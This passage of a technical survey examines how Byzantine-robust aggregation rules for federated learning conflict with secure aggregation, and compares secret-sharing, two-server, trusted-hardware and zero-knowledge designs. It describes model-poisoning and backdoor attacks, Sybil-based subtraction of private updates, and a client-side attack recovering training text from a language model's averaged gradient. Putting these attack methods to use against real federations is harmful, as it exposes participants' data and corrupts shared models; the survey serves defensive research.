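$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y.$$

A client can compute the length of its own update, and secure aggregation could add up the lengths. But the last term combines two clients' private vectors, so neither client can compute it alone. A malicious client could also report a false length.

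Fung and colleagues therefore exclude secure aggregation from FoolsGold's setting: "We assume that these types of obfuscations are not used". Many other defences have the same limitation. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* notes that robust rules typically "assume access to raw or lightly processed model updates". *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes two more defences that cannot judge a client from the total: FLTrust, which bases its trust in clients on a small data set that the server holds, and FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates don't fit their own past behaviour.

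### What does each rule need to know?

| Rule | What decides the result | How the server combines the updates | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Squared distance between every two updates | Sum over the chosen clients | A value for f |
| Bulyan | The same distances, and the order of the selected values on every coordinate | Average of the middle values, which can come from different clients on each coordinate | A value for f, and at least 4f + 3 clients |
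| FoolsGold | Similarity between every two clients' histories | Weighted sum | Lasting identities, so that each update joins the right history |
| DRACO | Whether messages are equal, or which of them fail to decode | Sum of the majority answers, or the decoded sum | Several participants with the same examples |

Multi-Krum needs the least information about individual updates. With 100 clients, the server can choose the updates from the 4,950 pairwise distances alone, however many weights the model has. Only this choice conflicts with masking. The server then sums the chosen updates, which secure aggregation already allows, because the server can treat the rejected clients as if they had dropped out. In the three-client example, rejecting C gives 20, the sum of the other two updates.

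Bulyan needs much more computation. With 100 clients and f = 20, it selects 60 updates and then has to find the median of 60 values for each of the digit network's 1.66 million coordinates. FoolsGold needs only one similarity per pair of clients, but it computes that similarity from each client's history of updates, and masks hide the individual updates. DRACO looks for messages that agree, but two workers with the same gradient would send different messages because their masks differ.

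None of these entries includes a requirement that the server see an update. Judging by their definitions, the rules only need someone or something to compute certain functions of the individual updates, such as distances or an ordering. A trusted third party could receive all the updates, run Multi-Krum and give the server only the final average. Some cryptographic protocols aim to replace that third party.

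The median, the trimmed average and Multi-Krum are incompatible with secure aggregation protocols that reveal only a sum, as the five-number example shows. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether these rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, but the open question is whether protocols that reveal something other than a plain sum can be efficient enough.

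Even a perfect protocol can't hide what the rule outputs. Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so the server would see a raw update, though perhaps not the name of the client that sent it. Multi-Krum with a large m reveals much less. How much FoolsGold reveals is unpredictable, because it can give all clients but one a weight of zero, as in the example with A, B and an honest client, and its output is then a single client's update.

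### Masks hide attackers too

Secure aggregation protects clients from the server, but it does not protect the model from clients, and it makes their attacks harder to notice. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters because masking hides each local model. In the three-client example, C could raise the sum by 20 by adding 20 to its message. The server would then receive 13 from C instead of 93, and both numbers look equally random.

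The proof that one Byzantine client can control any fixed weighted average still applies here, and the operator can no longer run the simple check that would have caught the −10 in the five-number example. It also can't identify the malicious client afterwards, because it never had the individual updates.

Rounding only weakly limits the damage a malicious client can do. In Flower (2024), an open-source framework for federated learning, clients round each number to one of 2²² levels and add masks modulo 2³². The server sends these limits to the clients, but an attacker can ignore them because each client's own software applies them. The modulus is much larger than the number of levels so that the sum from about a thousand honest clients doesn't overflow, and a single malicious client can use that whole range. Clients also mask the number of examples they trained on, which serves as their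 weight. It would therefore also be harder to spot a client that inflates this number by cloning data, a trick Fung and colleagues pointed out.

Descriptions of these protocols can mislead, because cryptographers and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "Byzantine" or "malicious" clients. Del Pozzo and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to uncover other clients' updates, attackers who send malformed messages, and attackers who send well-formed updates that sabotage the model. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues addresses the first kind and clients that drop out, while Multi-Krum and the other rules defend against the last kind. A protocol proved secure against malicious clients may therefore offer no protection against poisoning.

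Morona-Mínguez and colleagues address this by explicitly assuming that clients follow the protocol. They have in mind groups such as hospitals that know one another and can sign agreements before training, although agreements don't prevent software bugs.

### What does the sum give away?

The guarantee is that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, so it doesn't cover anything the sum itself reveals. With two clients, each can subtract its own update from the total and read the other's. Flower's code stops a round that has fewer than two clients, but allows one with exactly two. Sybils, or fake clients, make this worse, because a server that fills a round with its own Sybils and admits one real person can subtract the fake updates and get that person's raw update without violating the guarantee.

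Overlapping sums can also leak individual updates. If one sum covers B, C and D and another covers only B and C, the difference is D's update. Such overlaps arise naturally in decentralised learning, where there is no server and each participant combines its neighbours' models. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) presents an attack on these networks in which participants who follow the protocol but pool what they receive can recover others' original updates. They could then use those updates to reconstruct training data. The attack does not work in the classic round with one server and one sum, because there are no overlapping sums to compare. But a defence that uses the sums of several overlapping groups to narrow down an attacker would create the same vulnerability.

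The most striking recent result needs no overlap and no dishonest server. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, the attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It compares the shared model before and after a round, which gives it the average gradient, and subtracts its own contribution. Fung and colleagues had assumed that clients could see this total but not any individual's gradient. The attack shows that for text the total can be enough:

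1. The attacker finds which tokens the other clients used. In models that keep separate tables for reading and for predicting tokens, only the used tokens have a non-zero gradient in the reading table.
2. It assembles candidate sentences from these tokens one token at a time, guided by the gradient of the model's last layer and by how fluent the text is.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether the total contains it in consistent proportions.
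4. It subtracts the confirmed sentences from the total and starts again, now with less interference.

In one test, four other clients each trained a small language model on 32 film-review snippets of up to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 texts word for word, 51 in the first pass and 49 in seven more, and produced no false ones. The texts totaled 2,048 tokens, while earlier attacks stop working at 768, the length of the model's internal vectors.

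The attack's recovery rate falls towards zero as the number of tokens grows further. With passages of up to 96 tokens, a third of the texts that the attacker believed it had confirmed were wrong. The full method works only on one family of language models, which includes GPT-J, and a reduced version is less precise on others. Even if each phone contributed only one short text, a round with 5,000 phones would contain at least 80,000 tokens, which is probably too many for the attack. Five law firms fine-tuning a model on short documents are more exposed.

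Limiting the size of the gradients made no difference, but adding random noise stopped the attack at every noise level tested. The rounding that masking requires is also a kind of noise, and it might weaken the attack slightly, but it is not a reliable defense.

The server doesn't have to see the sum. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so the server adds up encrypted updates and the clients decrypt the result together. But the clients still see the sum, and the attacker described above is a client.

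### What do current software and deployments offer?

Flower offers both Multi-Krum and secure aggregation, but not together. Its Multi-Krum code for the newer programming interface reads every client's unmasked numbers and computes the distances with the formula above (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, 2025). The secure aggregation code accepts only programs written for the older interface and stops with an error otherwise. Flower's documentation for version 1.32 still presents this code as the way to use secure aggregation, and the *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to the code from version 1.28 in April to 1.33 in August.

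A user could write a Krum-type rule for the older interface and switch on secure aggregation. The rule would run without an error but filter nothing, because after unmasking, the code overwrites every client's result with the combined average and passes these copies to the rule. With the five updates from the introduction and equal weights, the rule would receive −1.2 five times. All the distances would be zero and all the scores would tie, so Multi-Krum would return −1.2, the same result as plain averaging. This follows from reading the code. Flower's documentation of the workflow says that only the aggregate reaches the rule but doesn't warn about this consequence, so an operator who missed that line would believe that a defence was running.

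NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* instead describes secure aggregation on a server inside a confidential virtual machine, a kind of trusted execution environment. The system runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics cards that the customer installs on its premises.

Google has moved in a similar direction and now trains Gboard, the kind of product for which Bonawitz and colleagues designed their masks, on protected hardware. Masked updates still suit federations of organisations, where Morona-Mínguez and colleagues call private aggregation a central building block of practical deployments. Protected hardware eases the conflict between filtering and privacy, because the program inside can read each contribution and could, in principle, run Multi-Krum before it releases anything.

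## Can the rules be computed without anyone seeing the updates?

Multi-Krum chooses updates based on the distances between them, so the server doesn't need to see the updates if someone else can compute the distances. Secret sharing makes this possible by having clients split their updates into pieces, rather than only their masks as in the masking protocol.

### Distances from pieces

Suppose client A's update is 9 and client B's is 11, and each client divides its update into pieces for three holders. A hides its 9 as the height at position 0 of a straight line with a random slope. If the slope is 5, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 14, 19 and 24, and each holder gets one of them. B does the same with a slope of 2. Each holder then subtracts one of its two pieces from the other and squares the result.

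| Holder | Piece from A | Piece from B | Difference | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 17 | 7 | 49 |

The difference of two straight lines is a straight line, and its square is a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, and the one through heights 1, 16 and 49 has height 4 at position 0. This is the squared distance between the updates 9 and 11, computed without any holder learning either update.

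For a model with a million weights, each holder adds up its million squares before reporting, so the server receives one number per holder for each pair of clients. The server runs Multi-Krum on the resulting distances and announces the chosen clients. Each holder then adds up its pieces from those clients, and the server reconstructs the sum of their updates from these totals.

A malicious holder can report a false square. With extra holders, the server can correct it in the same way as DRACO's cyclic code. If one of five holders lies, only the correct parabola passes through four of the five reports. For any T holders to learn nothing by pooling their pieces, the server needs 2T + 1 reports, plus two more for each liar it must tolerate.

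### Two servers that don't collude

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, use two servers as the only holders. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it, and sends one to each server. To multiply hidden numbers, the servers use Beaver triples, which are random numbers a, b and c = ab that they hold in split form before training starts. To multiply x by y, they reveal only x − a and y − b, and then use

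$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b).$$

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. For the difference of −2 between A and B, with a = 5 and b = 7, the servers reveal −7 and −9 and obtain 35 − 49 − 45 + 63 = 4.

One server learns all the distances and runs the rule, while the other holds the model and learns only the final result. That result is the same as running the rule on unprotected updates, so the protocol tolerates as many Byzantine clients as the rule does, up to just under half. Clients upload twice as much as in plain averaging but never communicate with one another, so the protocol still works if a client drops out. If the two servers collude, they can read every update.

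He and colleagues measured the running time using Krum with five clients and a neural network of 1.2 million weights on a single laptop processor. They describe the extra time as moderate, even after adjusting for realistic network speeds. But the published algorithm has the servers exchange two masked vectors for each pair of clients, and the number of pairs grows from 10 with five clients to 4,950 with a hundred. With a hundred clients and the digit network of 1.66 million weights, at four bytes per number, the servers would send 66 GB in each direction per round, which takes about nine minutes at the 1 Gbit/s assumed in the test. Masking each update once, instead of each difference, would cut this to about 0.7 GB.

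The proof also treats each half of a split update as independent of the update, even though clients may split real numbers without rounding them. No random real number can hide another perfectly, because no distribution makes all real numbers equally likely. Rounding and working modulo a fixed number, as the masking protocol does, would fix this.

### BREA: the clients hold the pieces

A federation with only one server can use the clients themselves as holders. So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, do this in a protocol called BREA. It works if

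$$n \geq 2f + 1 + \max\{m+2,\; D+2T\},$$

where m is the number of updates Multi-Krum keeps, D the number of clients that may drop out, and T the number that may pool their pieces. With ten hospitals and f = 2, the server can keep only three updates. This limit comes from the convergence proof, which uses the iterated version of Multi-Krum from the 2017 preprint.

So and colleagues tested BREA on handwritten digits with 40 clients, 12 of them Byzantine. It converged about as fast as plain averaging did without attackers. The Byzantine clients sent random vectors, a crude attack that Multi-Krum already handles well without privacy protection.

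This adds a lot of traffic between clients, because each client sends every other client a piece as long as its whole update. With 100 clients and the digit network, that is 166 million numbers per client, a hundred times as many as in plain averaging. In a round with 5,000 phones, each phone would upload 33 GB. Ordinary secure aggregation less than doubles a client's traffic. Each client also has to do all the work that the server does in ordinary Multi-Krum, which with 100 clients means computing 4,950 distances on its pieces.

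A malicious client could hand out pieces that don't lie on one curve. To prevent this, clients publish commitments, numbers that let the others check their pieces. For a rounded weight w, the commitment is ψ^w modulo a large prime, where ψ is a fixed public number. According to So and colleagues, nobody can recover w because finding the exponent is hard, but it is hard only if w could be almost any number. Their experiments rounded to steps of 1/1,024, so a weight change between −1 and 1 has only 2,049 possible values. Anyone can compute ψ to the power of each one and look up the match. Since the commitments go to every client, the protocol as published lets any client read all the updates. Including a random number for each weight in the commitments would fix this.

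### Shorter pieces

*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) reduces BREA's traffic by cutting each update into K blocks and hiding all the blocks in one curve, so each piece is only 1/K as long. But squaring such a curve no longer gives the squared distance between two updates. If their difference has the blocks 3 and 4, the curve starts with 3 + 4x, and the constant term of its square is 9, while the squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25.

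Each client therefore shares its blocks a second time in reverse order, and the holders multiply the two versions:

$$(3+4x)(4+3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x^2.$$

The middle coefficient, 25, is 3² + 4², the squared distance. The other coefficients would reveal the product of the blocks, so clients add random noise to them.

The number of blocks, K, can be at most (n − D + 1)/2 − f − T. With 100 clients and f, T and D all equal to 10, K can be as high as 25. Each client then sends about 13 million numbers, compared with 166 million in BREA. With ten hospitals, f = 2 and T = 2, K is 1 and the saving disappears.

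These comparisons, like those of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, count numbers rather than bytes. Their commitments cover a whole block at once, which prevents anyone from looking up single weights. But the usual level of security requires arithmetic modulo a prime of at least 256 bits, so each number takes 32 bytes instead of 4. In the example with K = 25, a client uploads 64 times as many bytes as in plain averaging. The commitments also need a trusted authority to set up their public parameters.

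*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* avoids large primes by hiding data with Gaussian noise. Helpers can apply almost any function to the encoded data, and the decoder recovers an approximate result. The scheme limits how much colluding helpers can learn, but they may still learn something. The approximation also needs fairly smooth functions, but Krum's choice can jump from one client to another after a tiny change in one update.

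### Private filtering for uneven data

BREA and ByzSecAgg both run Multi-Krum directly on the clients' updates, which works poorly when the clients' data differ. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) adds the nearest-neighbour mixing described earlier.

The difficulty is to compute the mixtures without telling clients who is close to whom. The protocol works as follows:

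1. The clients share their updates and compute distances on the pieces, as in BREA. The server works out each client's nearest neighbours.
2. The server asks the clients for the sum of each group of neighbours, with queries constructed so that clients can't tell which updates the sum includes.
3. Before answering, the clients add a common random vector that the server doesn't know, so the server receives only masked sums.
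4. The server splits each masked sum into pieces and returns them. The clients remove the mask and hold pieces of the mixtures.
5. The clients compute distances between the mixtures, the server runs Krum or Multi-Krum, and the clients reveal the sum of the chosen mixtures.

Krum is safer to use here than on its own because it outputs a mixture of n − f updates instead of a single client's update.

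Egger and Bitar trained a simple digit classifier with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, on very uneven data. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing | Krum | Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 86.1% | 86.9% | 74.0% | 86.9% |
| Reversed gradient | 45.5% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 52.2% |
| Flipped signs | 52.8% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 61.5% |
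| Flipped labels | 87.1% | 89.3% | 62.1% | 89.7% |

Mixing helped against every attack, but the models were still poor under the reversed gradient and flipped signs.

The protocol tolerates f Byzantine clients if n is greater than both 3f and 2(T + f). Each client's traffic grows as n²d, compared with nd for BREA. Egger and Bitar reduce d, the length of each update. In one experiment, 15 clients fine-tuned a language model with 355 million weights. In each round, a client measured how its error changed when the model moved slightly in each of five random directions, and reported only those five changes. Over 20,000 steps, each client reported 100,000 numbers, far fewer than the 355 million in one ordinary update.

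The shared random vector is a serious weakness because every client knows it, and a single client working for the server can reveal it. The server would then have the exact sum for each group of neighbours, and it knows who is in each group. If the groups differ enough, it can use these sums to solve for every client's update. Egger and Bitar assume that no client colludes with the server, but an operator that can register one fake client can arrange such collusion.

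### The designs side by side

The table shows the results of applying the published conditions to 100 clients and the digit network, assuming that up to ten clients may pool their pieces and, for BREA and ByzSecAgg, that up to ten may drop out.

| Design | Who must not collude | Most Byzantine clients | Numbers each client sends | Who learns more than the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | 0 | 1.7 million | The server reads every update |
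| Two servers | The two servers | 48 | 3.3 million | One server learns the distances and the choice |
| BREA | More than ten clients, or the server and any client | 34 | 166 million | The server learns the distances, and everyone learns the choice |
| ByzSecAgg | More than ten clients | 34 | 13 million with f = 10, 166 million with f = 34 | As in BREA |
| Egger and Bitar's protocol | More than ten clients, or the server and any client | 33 | In the order of 17 billion | The server learns the distances between updates and between mixtures, and everyone learns the choice |

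Only the two-server figure is close to that of plain averaging. None of the single-server designs has published running times, so these costs are calculated from formulas.

### What do the distances give away?

He et al. argue that distances leak little because a distance doesn't show whether two updates differ slightly on every weight or enormously on one. This is true of a single distance, but all the pairwise distances together determine the updates' positions relative to one another, leaving only the shift, rotation and mirroring of the whole arrangement undetermined.

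For a model with one weight, the server can use the distances between the updates and the average of the chosen ones to narrow the updates down to two possibilities. If the updates are 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and −10, Multi-Krum chooses the first four, whose average is 1.0. The only other possibility is the mirror image, in which 0.9 and 1.1 trade places and −10 becomes 12. With a million weights, the arrangement can rotate in countless ways without changing the distances or the average, so the server can't reconstruct an update, but it can still see which hospitals have similar patients.

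A server with two fake clients can do more. Suppose it suspects that a particular patient's record is in some hospital's data. It computes the gradient g for that record, has one fake client send a vector of zeros, and has the other send g. For an honest client with update x, the protocol reveals ‖x‖² and ‖x − g‖², and therefore

$$x\cdot g = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert x-g\rVert^2\right).$$

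This gives the cosine similarity between the update and the record's gradient, which is the membership test described earlier for raw updates. Ten fake clients can test nine records against every honest client in each round. Revealing only the distances therefore protects against reconstruction but hardly against membership inference.

The privacy proofs are consistent with this. ByzSecAgg's proof covers a server that colludes with up to T clients, but guarantees only that the server learns nothing beyond the sum and the distances. The BREA paper excludes collusion between server and clients from its scope, and its privacy proof doesn't examine what the distances reveal.

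### Changing selections

The list of chosen clients creates another leak, because overlapping sums can expose single updates even when every sum covers the same number of clients. Suppose three clients have the updates 9, 11 and −5. If the server learns the sum of each pair (20, 4 and 6), it can compute the first client's update as (20 + 4 − 6)/2 = 9.

In practice, clients compute new updates each round, so sums from different rounds don't cancel exactly. Momentum weakens this protection because a client's running average changes little between rounds. If the model is changing slowly and β = 0.99, three such sums from successive rounds would give the server one client's momentum, with an error about an eighth as large as the random noise remaining in that momentum. To separate all the clients when there are 100 of them, the server needs at least 100 different selections, and the updates drift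 further in that time.

A dishonest server wouldn't have to wait, because in BREA, with T = 10 and no false reports, it can reconstruct a sum from the totals of only 11 clients. It could therefore send a different list to each of nine groups of 11 clients and obtain nine different sums of the same updates. Both BREA and ByzSecAgg rule this out by assuming that the server broadcasts one list to everyone, so an implementation needs a way for clients to confirm that they all received the same list. So et al. suggest that clients refuse to answer if the list is too short. That stops the server from choosing a single client, but not from comparing the sums for longer lists.

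The design by He and colleagues partly closes both leaks. The server that sees the distances never sees the sum, and the other server never sees the distances or the choice. Egger and Bitar's design hides the neighbours from the clients, and another round of disguised queries would also hide the final choice from the clients. Neither design hides the distances from whoever runs the rule.

### Why is Bulyan so much more expensive?

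To hide the distances as well, the holders would have to run the whole rule on their pieces, including its comparisons. They can add hidden numbers without exchanging messages, and one multiplication takes little work. Comparing two hidden numbers takes much more, because the holders must in effect work through the binary digits, which requires many multiplications and messages.

The holders also need to sort with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that works for any input. An ordinary sorting program chooses each step based on earlier comparisons, so its steps would reveal the order of the values. One standard sorting network sorts up to 64 values with 543 comparisons and up to 128 values with 1,471.

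With 100 clients, Multi-Krum sorts each client's distances and then the scores, which takes 101 sorts and about 149,000 comparisons, whatever the size of the model. With f = 20, Bulyan must also sort 60 values on every coordinate. For the digit network, this takes about 900 million comparisons per round, 6,000 times as many as Multi-Krum.

Hiding the distances between updates in Multi-Krum is probably practical with two servers on a fast link. After the 149,000 comparisons, the servers would multiply each update by a hidden 0 or 1, as the protocol by He and colleagues already does. BREA and ByzSecAgg avoid these comparisons by revealing the distances to the server. Bulyan can't do the same with the values on each coordinate, because revealing them would reveal the updates.

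According to *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), a system called Sable computes the trimmed average of each coordinate on encrypted updates, using a single powerful server that follows the protocol. Egger and Bitar's claim that this average "cannot be made private" is therefore too strong.

### Giskard: finding a median by counting

Giskard, a protocol by Touat and colleagues, avoids secure comparisons by having each client compare its own values. It finds the median of each coordinate by repeatedly counting how many clients have a value below some threshold.

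Suppose four honest clients have the values 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, a malicious one always answers "below", and all values must lie between −4 and 4. The median is the point at which the number of "below" answers reaches three of five.

1. The threshold is 0. Only the malicious client answers "below", so the median must be higher.
2. The threshold is 2. All five answer "below", so the median must be lower.
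3. The threshold is 1. Four answer "below", so the median is at most 1.
4. The thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 each get one answer, and 0.9375 gets two. The search closes in on 1.

Each client secret-shares its answer b, which should be 0 or 1. The holders of the shares check this by computing b(1 − b) on them, which must be zero, and replace any invalid answer with 0. A malicious client can therefore change each count by at most one.

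Giskard has no server. It arranges the clients into a tree of small, randomly chosen committees, which add up the answers and pass the totals upwards. The top committee adds random noise and reveals only the noisy count. Nobody learns any distances or which clients were chosen. The guarantee assumes that fewer than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine and that the attacker picks which clients to corrupt before the committees form.

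This is the only one of these designs that prevents both leaks, but it requires enormous traffic. With 10% of clients malicious, the busiest client sends and receives 392 GB in a network of 1,000 clients and 1.99 TB in a network of a million, where generating the noise accounts for most of the traffic. These figures are for finding the median of one number per client in ten steps. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a round for the digit network would be impractical.

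Touat and colleagues stress how much less traffic Giskard needs than a design that sends everything to one committee. With a million clients, Giskard cuts the busiest client's traffic 722-fold if 1% of clients are malicious, about 310-fold at 5%, and only about 14-fold at 20%.

Separate accuracy tests used unprotected updates, with 100 clients and 25 attackers who could see everything. Under the reversed-gradient attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 57% accuracy on nearly even data and 21% on moderately uneven data. The median of each coordinate is a weak rule for uneven data, whether or not it is computed privately.

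### FoolsGold and cosine filters

Less of this work covers FoolsGold, although most of the rule would be easy to adapt. Holders can add each round's pieces to their running totals, which gives them pieces of every client's history without any communication. They can compute cosine similarities from just the distances between histories and each history's length, which is its distance from zero. The server could then do the pardoning, rescaling and logit steps openly, and the whole procedure would need roughly the same resources as Multi-Krum.

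The server would learn all the similarities, though, and these would become more revealing over time because histories contain less noise than single updates. The same holders would also have to return every round, which is possible for two permanent servers but not for phones.

The private protocols closest to FoolsGold use cosine similarity differently from FoolsGold. SecureDL, which Touat and colleagues describe, filters updates by cosine similarity in a network without a server. SecureDL scales badly because every client exchanges messages with every other client, and its filtering rule has no formal robustness guarantee.

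According to Egger and Bitar, ByITFL privately computes FLTrust, which weights clients by how well their updates agree with one that the server computes from its own data. It reveals neither distances nor similarities, and its privacy doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. But the server needs a suitable public data set, and each client's traffic includes a term that grows with the fourth power of the number of clients. A later version reduces the traffic by adding a trusted third party. Neither protocol looks for fake clients whose updates resemble one another, as FoolsGold does.

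### Letting a sealed processor run the rule

Trusted execution environments avoid almost all of this overhead. The processor signs a statement of which program it is running, which is called attestation. Each client checks the statement, encrypts its update for that program and uploads it once. Inside the environment, the program decrypts the updates and runs Multi-Krum, Bulyan or FoolsGold in ordinary arithmetic. Computing the distances for 100 clients and the digit network takes a few seconds at most. Some robust rules already have versions tailored to Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment.

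In 2026, Google's system for Gboard and NVIDIA's FLARE both use such hardware for federated training. Clients of such a system depend on the chip's manufacturer, on the program not leaking data, and on whoever controls the machine.

An operator can sometimes observe which parts of memory a program reads, even though the contents are encrypted. Multi-Krum reads every update to compute the distances, which reveals nothing, but a simple implementation then rereads only the chosen updates to average them, which shows the operator who was chosen. The program can avoid this leak by multiplying each chosen update by 1 and every other update by 0, then adding them all up. Bulyan would need the sorting network here too, but 900 million ordinary comparisons take little compute.

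The operator also controls when the program starts and stops. If the operator can restart the program from an old saved state, it can run the same round twice and leave out one client the second time. The two outputs then differ because of that client, which brings back the subtraction problem. The program needs a reliable record of what it has already released, stored somewhere that the operator can't reset.

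Stealing the key that signs the attestations is worse, because the thief can then run any program and pass it off as the approved one. The 2018 Foreshadow attack stole such keys from Intel's SGX by exploiting how the processor executes instructions ahead of time, a flaw Intel could patch. In 2025, TEE.fail took keys from newer Intel and AMD machines through a device attached to their memory, which software updates can't easily prevent.

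That kind of attack requires physical access, so its importance depends on where the machine is. A data centre's operator could carry it out, unlike an outsider who breaks into the network, and the clients want protection from the operator. If a federation runs NVIDIA's system on its own premises, the hospital that hosts the server would be the operator.

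## What weaker checks work alongside masking, and what do they miss?

A federation without trusted hardware or a second independent server can keep ordinary secure aggregation and use a weaker check than Multi-Krum. Each client can prove that its hidden update meets a condition, usually a limit on its length, or clients can add up their updates in small groups so that the server can compare the group sums.

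### Proving something about a hidden update

In ordinary secure aggregation, a malicious client can ignore any limit on its update. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by letting the server verify a statement about a hidden number, such as that it is within the limit, without learning anything else about the number.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) builds such proofs into the masks. For each weight w, the client sends $g^w h^r$ instead of w + r, where r is the mask and g and h are fixed public elements of a number system in which exponents are hard to recover. The mask hides w, and the client can't later claim a different w. The server multiplies all the clients' messages, which adds up the exponents. It then removes the total of the masks and finds the sum of the weights by searching, which is quick because the sum is small.

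To prove that w lies between 0 and 7, the client commits in the same way to the three binary digits of w. It shows that the digits, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1, add up to w, and that each digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. To prove that the whole update's length is below a limit, it also commits to the square of every weight and proves that the squares add up to less than the square of the limit.

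The proof needs both parts because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 101, for example, the squares of 10 and 2 add up to 104, which becomes 3, so a long update would look short. The client must therefore first prove that each weight is small.

Lycklama and colleagues measured how long a client takes to prove that an update of 262,000 weights is within a length limit. A client with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds and sent 75 MB, 72 times as much data as without protection. A weaker machine took 514 seconds. If the limit applies only to individual weights, the server can check a random sample of them, picked after the client has committed to its update. This cut the stronger client's time from 154 seconds to 9.

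If a harmful update breaks the limit on at least 0.5% of its weights, checking a random sample of about 3,700 weights would miss it less than once in 100 million tries. But a sample of that size includes any particular weight only 1.4% of the time, so it would nearly always miss an update with one enormous weight, the attack that Bulyan was built to stop.

### Letting other clients check the proof

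In RoFL, one false proof stops the round, so a single malicious client can block training. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) removes the bad update instead and continues. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces, and the other clients check the proof on these pieces.

Suppose an update has the weights 3 and 4. The client takes the line f(x) = x + 2, which has height 3 at position 1 and height 4 at position 2, and squares it to get h(x) = x² + 4x + 4. The heights of h there are 9 and 16, which add up to the update's squared length, 25. The other clients receive pieces of the weights and of h. The server then announces a random position r, and the clients use their pieces to check that f(r)² = h(r). Two different parabolas meet in at most two places, so a false h almost certainly fails when r is chosen from about 7 × 10¹⁶ positions. The check reveals only whether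 the length is within the limit.

EIFFeL tolerates just under a third of clients being malicious. With 1,000 numbers per update and 100 clients, it ran 5.2 times as fast as BREA, which has to compute a distance for every pair of clients. But each client handles pieces of everyone's update. At 10,000 numbers, a client computed for about 11 seconds and transferred 132 MB, and for the digit network's 1.66 million weights it would have to transfer about 22 GB. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use random projection to compress each update to at most 10,000 numbers. Accuracy fell only slightly on digits but by about 7% on CIFAR-10.

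ACORN (Bell et al., 2023) lets clients prove that their updates are within a length limit, with much less traffic. One version stops the training round when a client cheats, and the other finds and removes the cheater. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that the second version needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages with 1,000 clients, during which phones keep dropping out, while its own system needs three.

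| System | Numbers per update | Client's computing time | Client's traffic | After a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, length limit | 262,000 | 157 s | 75 MB | The round stops |
| RoFL, limit on sampled weights | 262,000 | 9 s | 51 MB | The round stops |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 10,000 | 11 s | 132 MB | The server drops the update |
| Armadillo, both limits | 16,000 | 15 s | 0.7 MB | The server drops the update |

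The machines differed, and Armadillo's figure comes from one thread of a laptop processor. Armadillo's proofs take time in proportion to the update's length, so the digit network would need about 25 minutes per round. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models.

Two servers that don't collude can check the lengths of updates more efficiently, as in ELSA (2023). However, Lycklama and colleagues learned from companies that organisations have struggled to set up such pairs of servers.

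### Proofs meant to survive quantum computers

Anyone who recorded RoFL's messages could use a large quantum computer to work out the exponents and read the updates. Newer schemes rely on lattice problems, which researchers expect to stay hard even for quantum computers. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI* (2026) uses such a scheme to prove that an update's length is below a public threshold.

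These proofs are easy to get wrong. In a typical one, the server sends a random challenge c, the client returns c times its secret plus blinding noise, and the server accepts if the answer is small. But a large secret can give a small answer. Modulo 101, for example, 51 is as far from zero as a number can be, but a challenge of 2 turns it into 102, which equals 1. A small answer therefore doesn't prove a small secret unless the protocol restricts the challenges or repeats the test. *TAPAS* (2026) argues that an earlier scheme, LZKSA, does neither, and that its answers can also leak information about the secret. Five months later, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adopted LZKSA's checks. If the criticism is right, a malicious client may be able to get around the limits in that scheme too.

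### What does a length limit stop?

Lycklama and colleagues tested length limits against backdoor attackers who knew the limit and adapted to it. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that clients report. Clients can lie about their lengths, but the median stays reliable as long as fewer than half do.

The limit works well against an attacker who appears once. Without it, one client that scaled up its update 30-fold on digits, or 100-fold on CIFAR-10, planted a backdoor in a single round, but every version of this attack failed once a limit was in place. A limit also stopped a single attacker who took part in every round and tried to make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s. On that task, the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero when attackers made up at most 6.6% of each round's clients, but passed 50% when they made up 26.7%.

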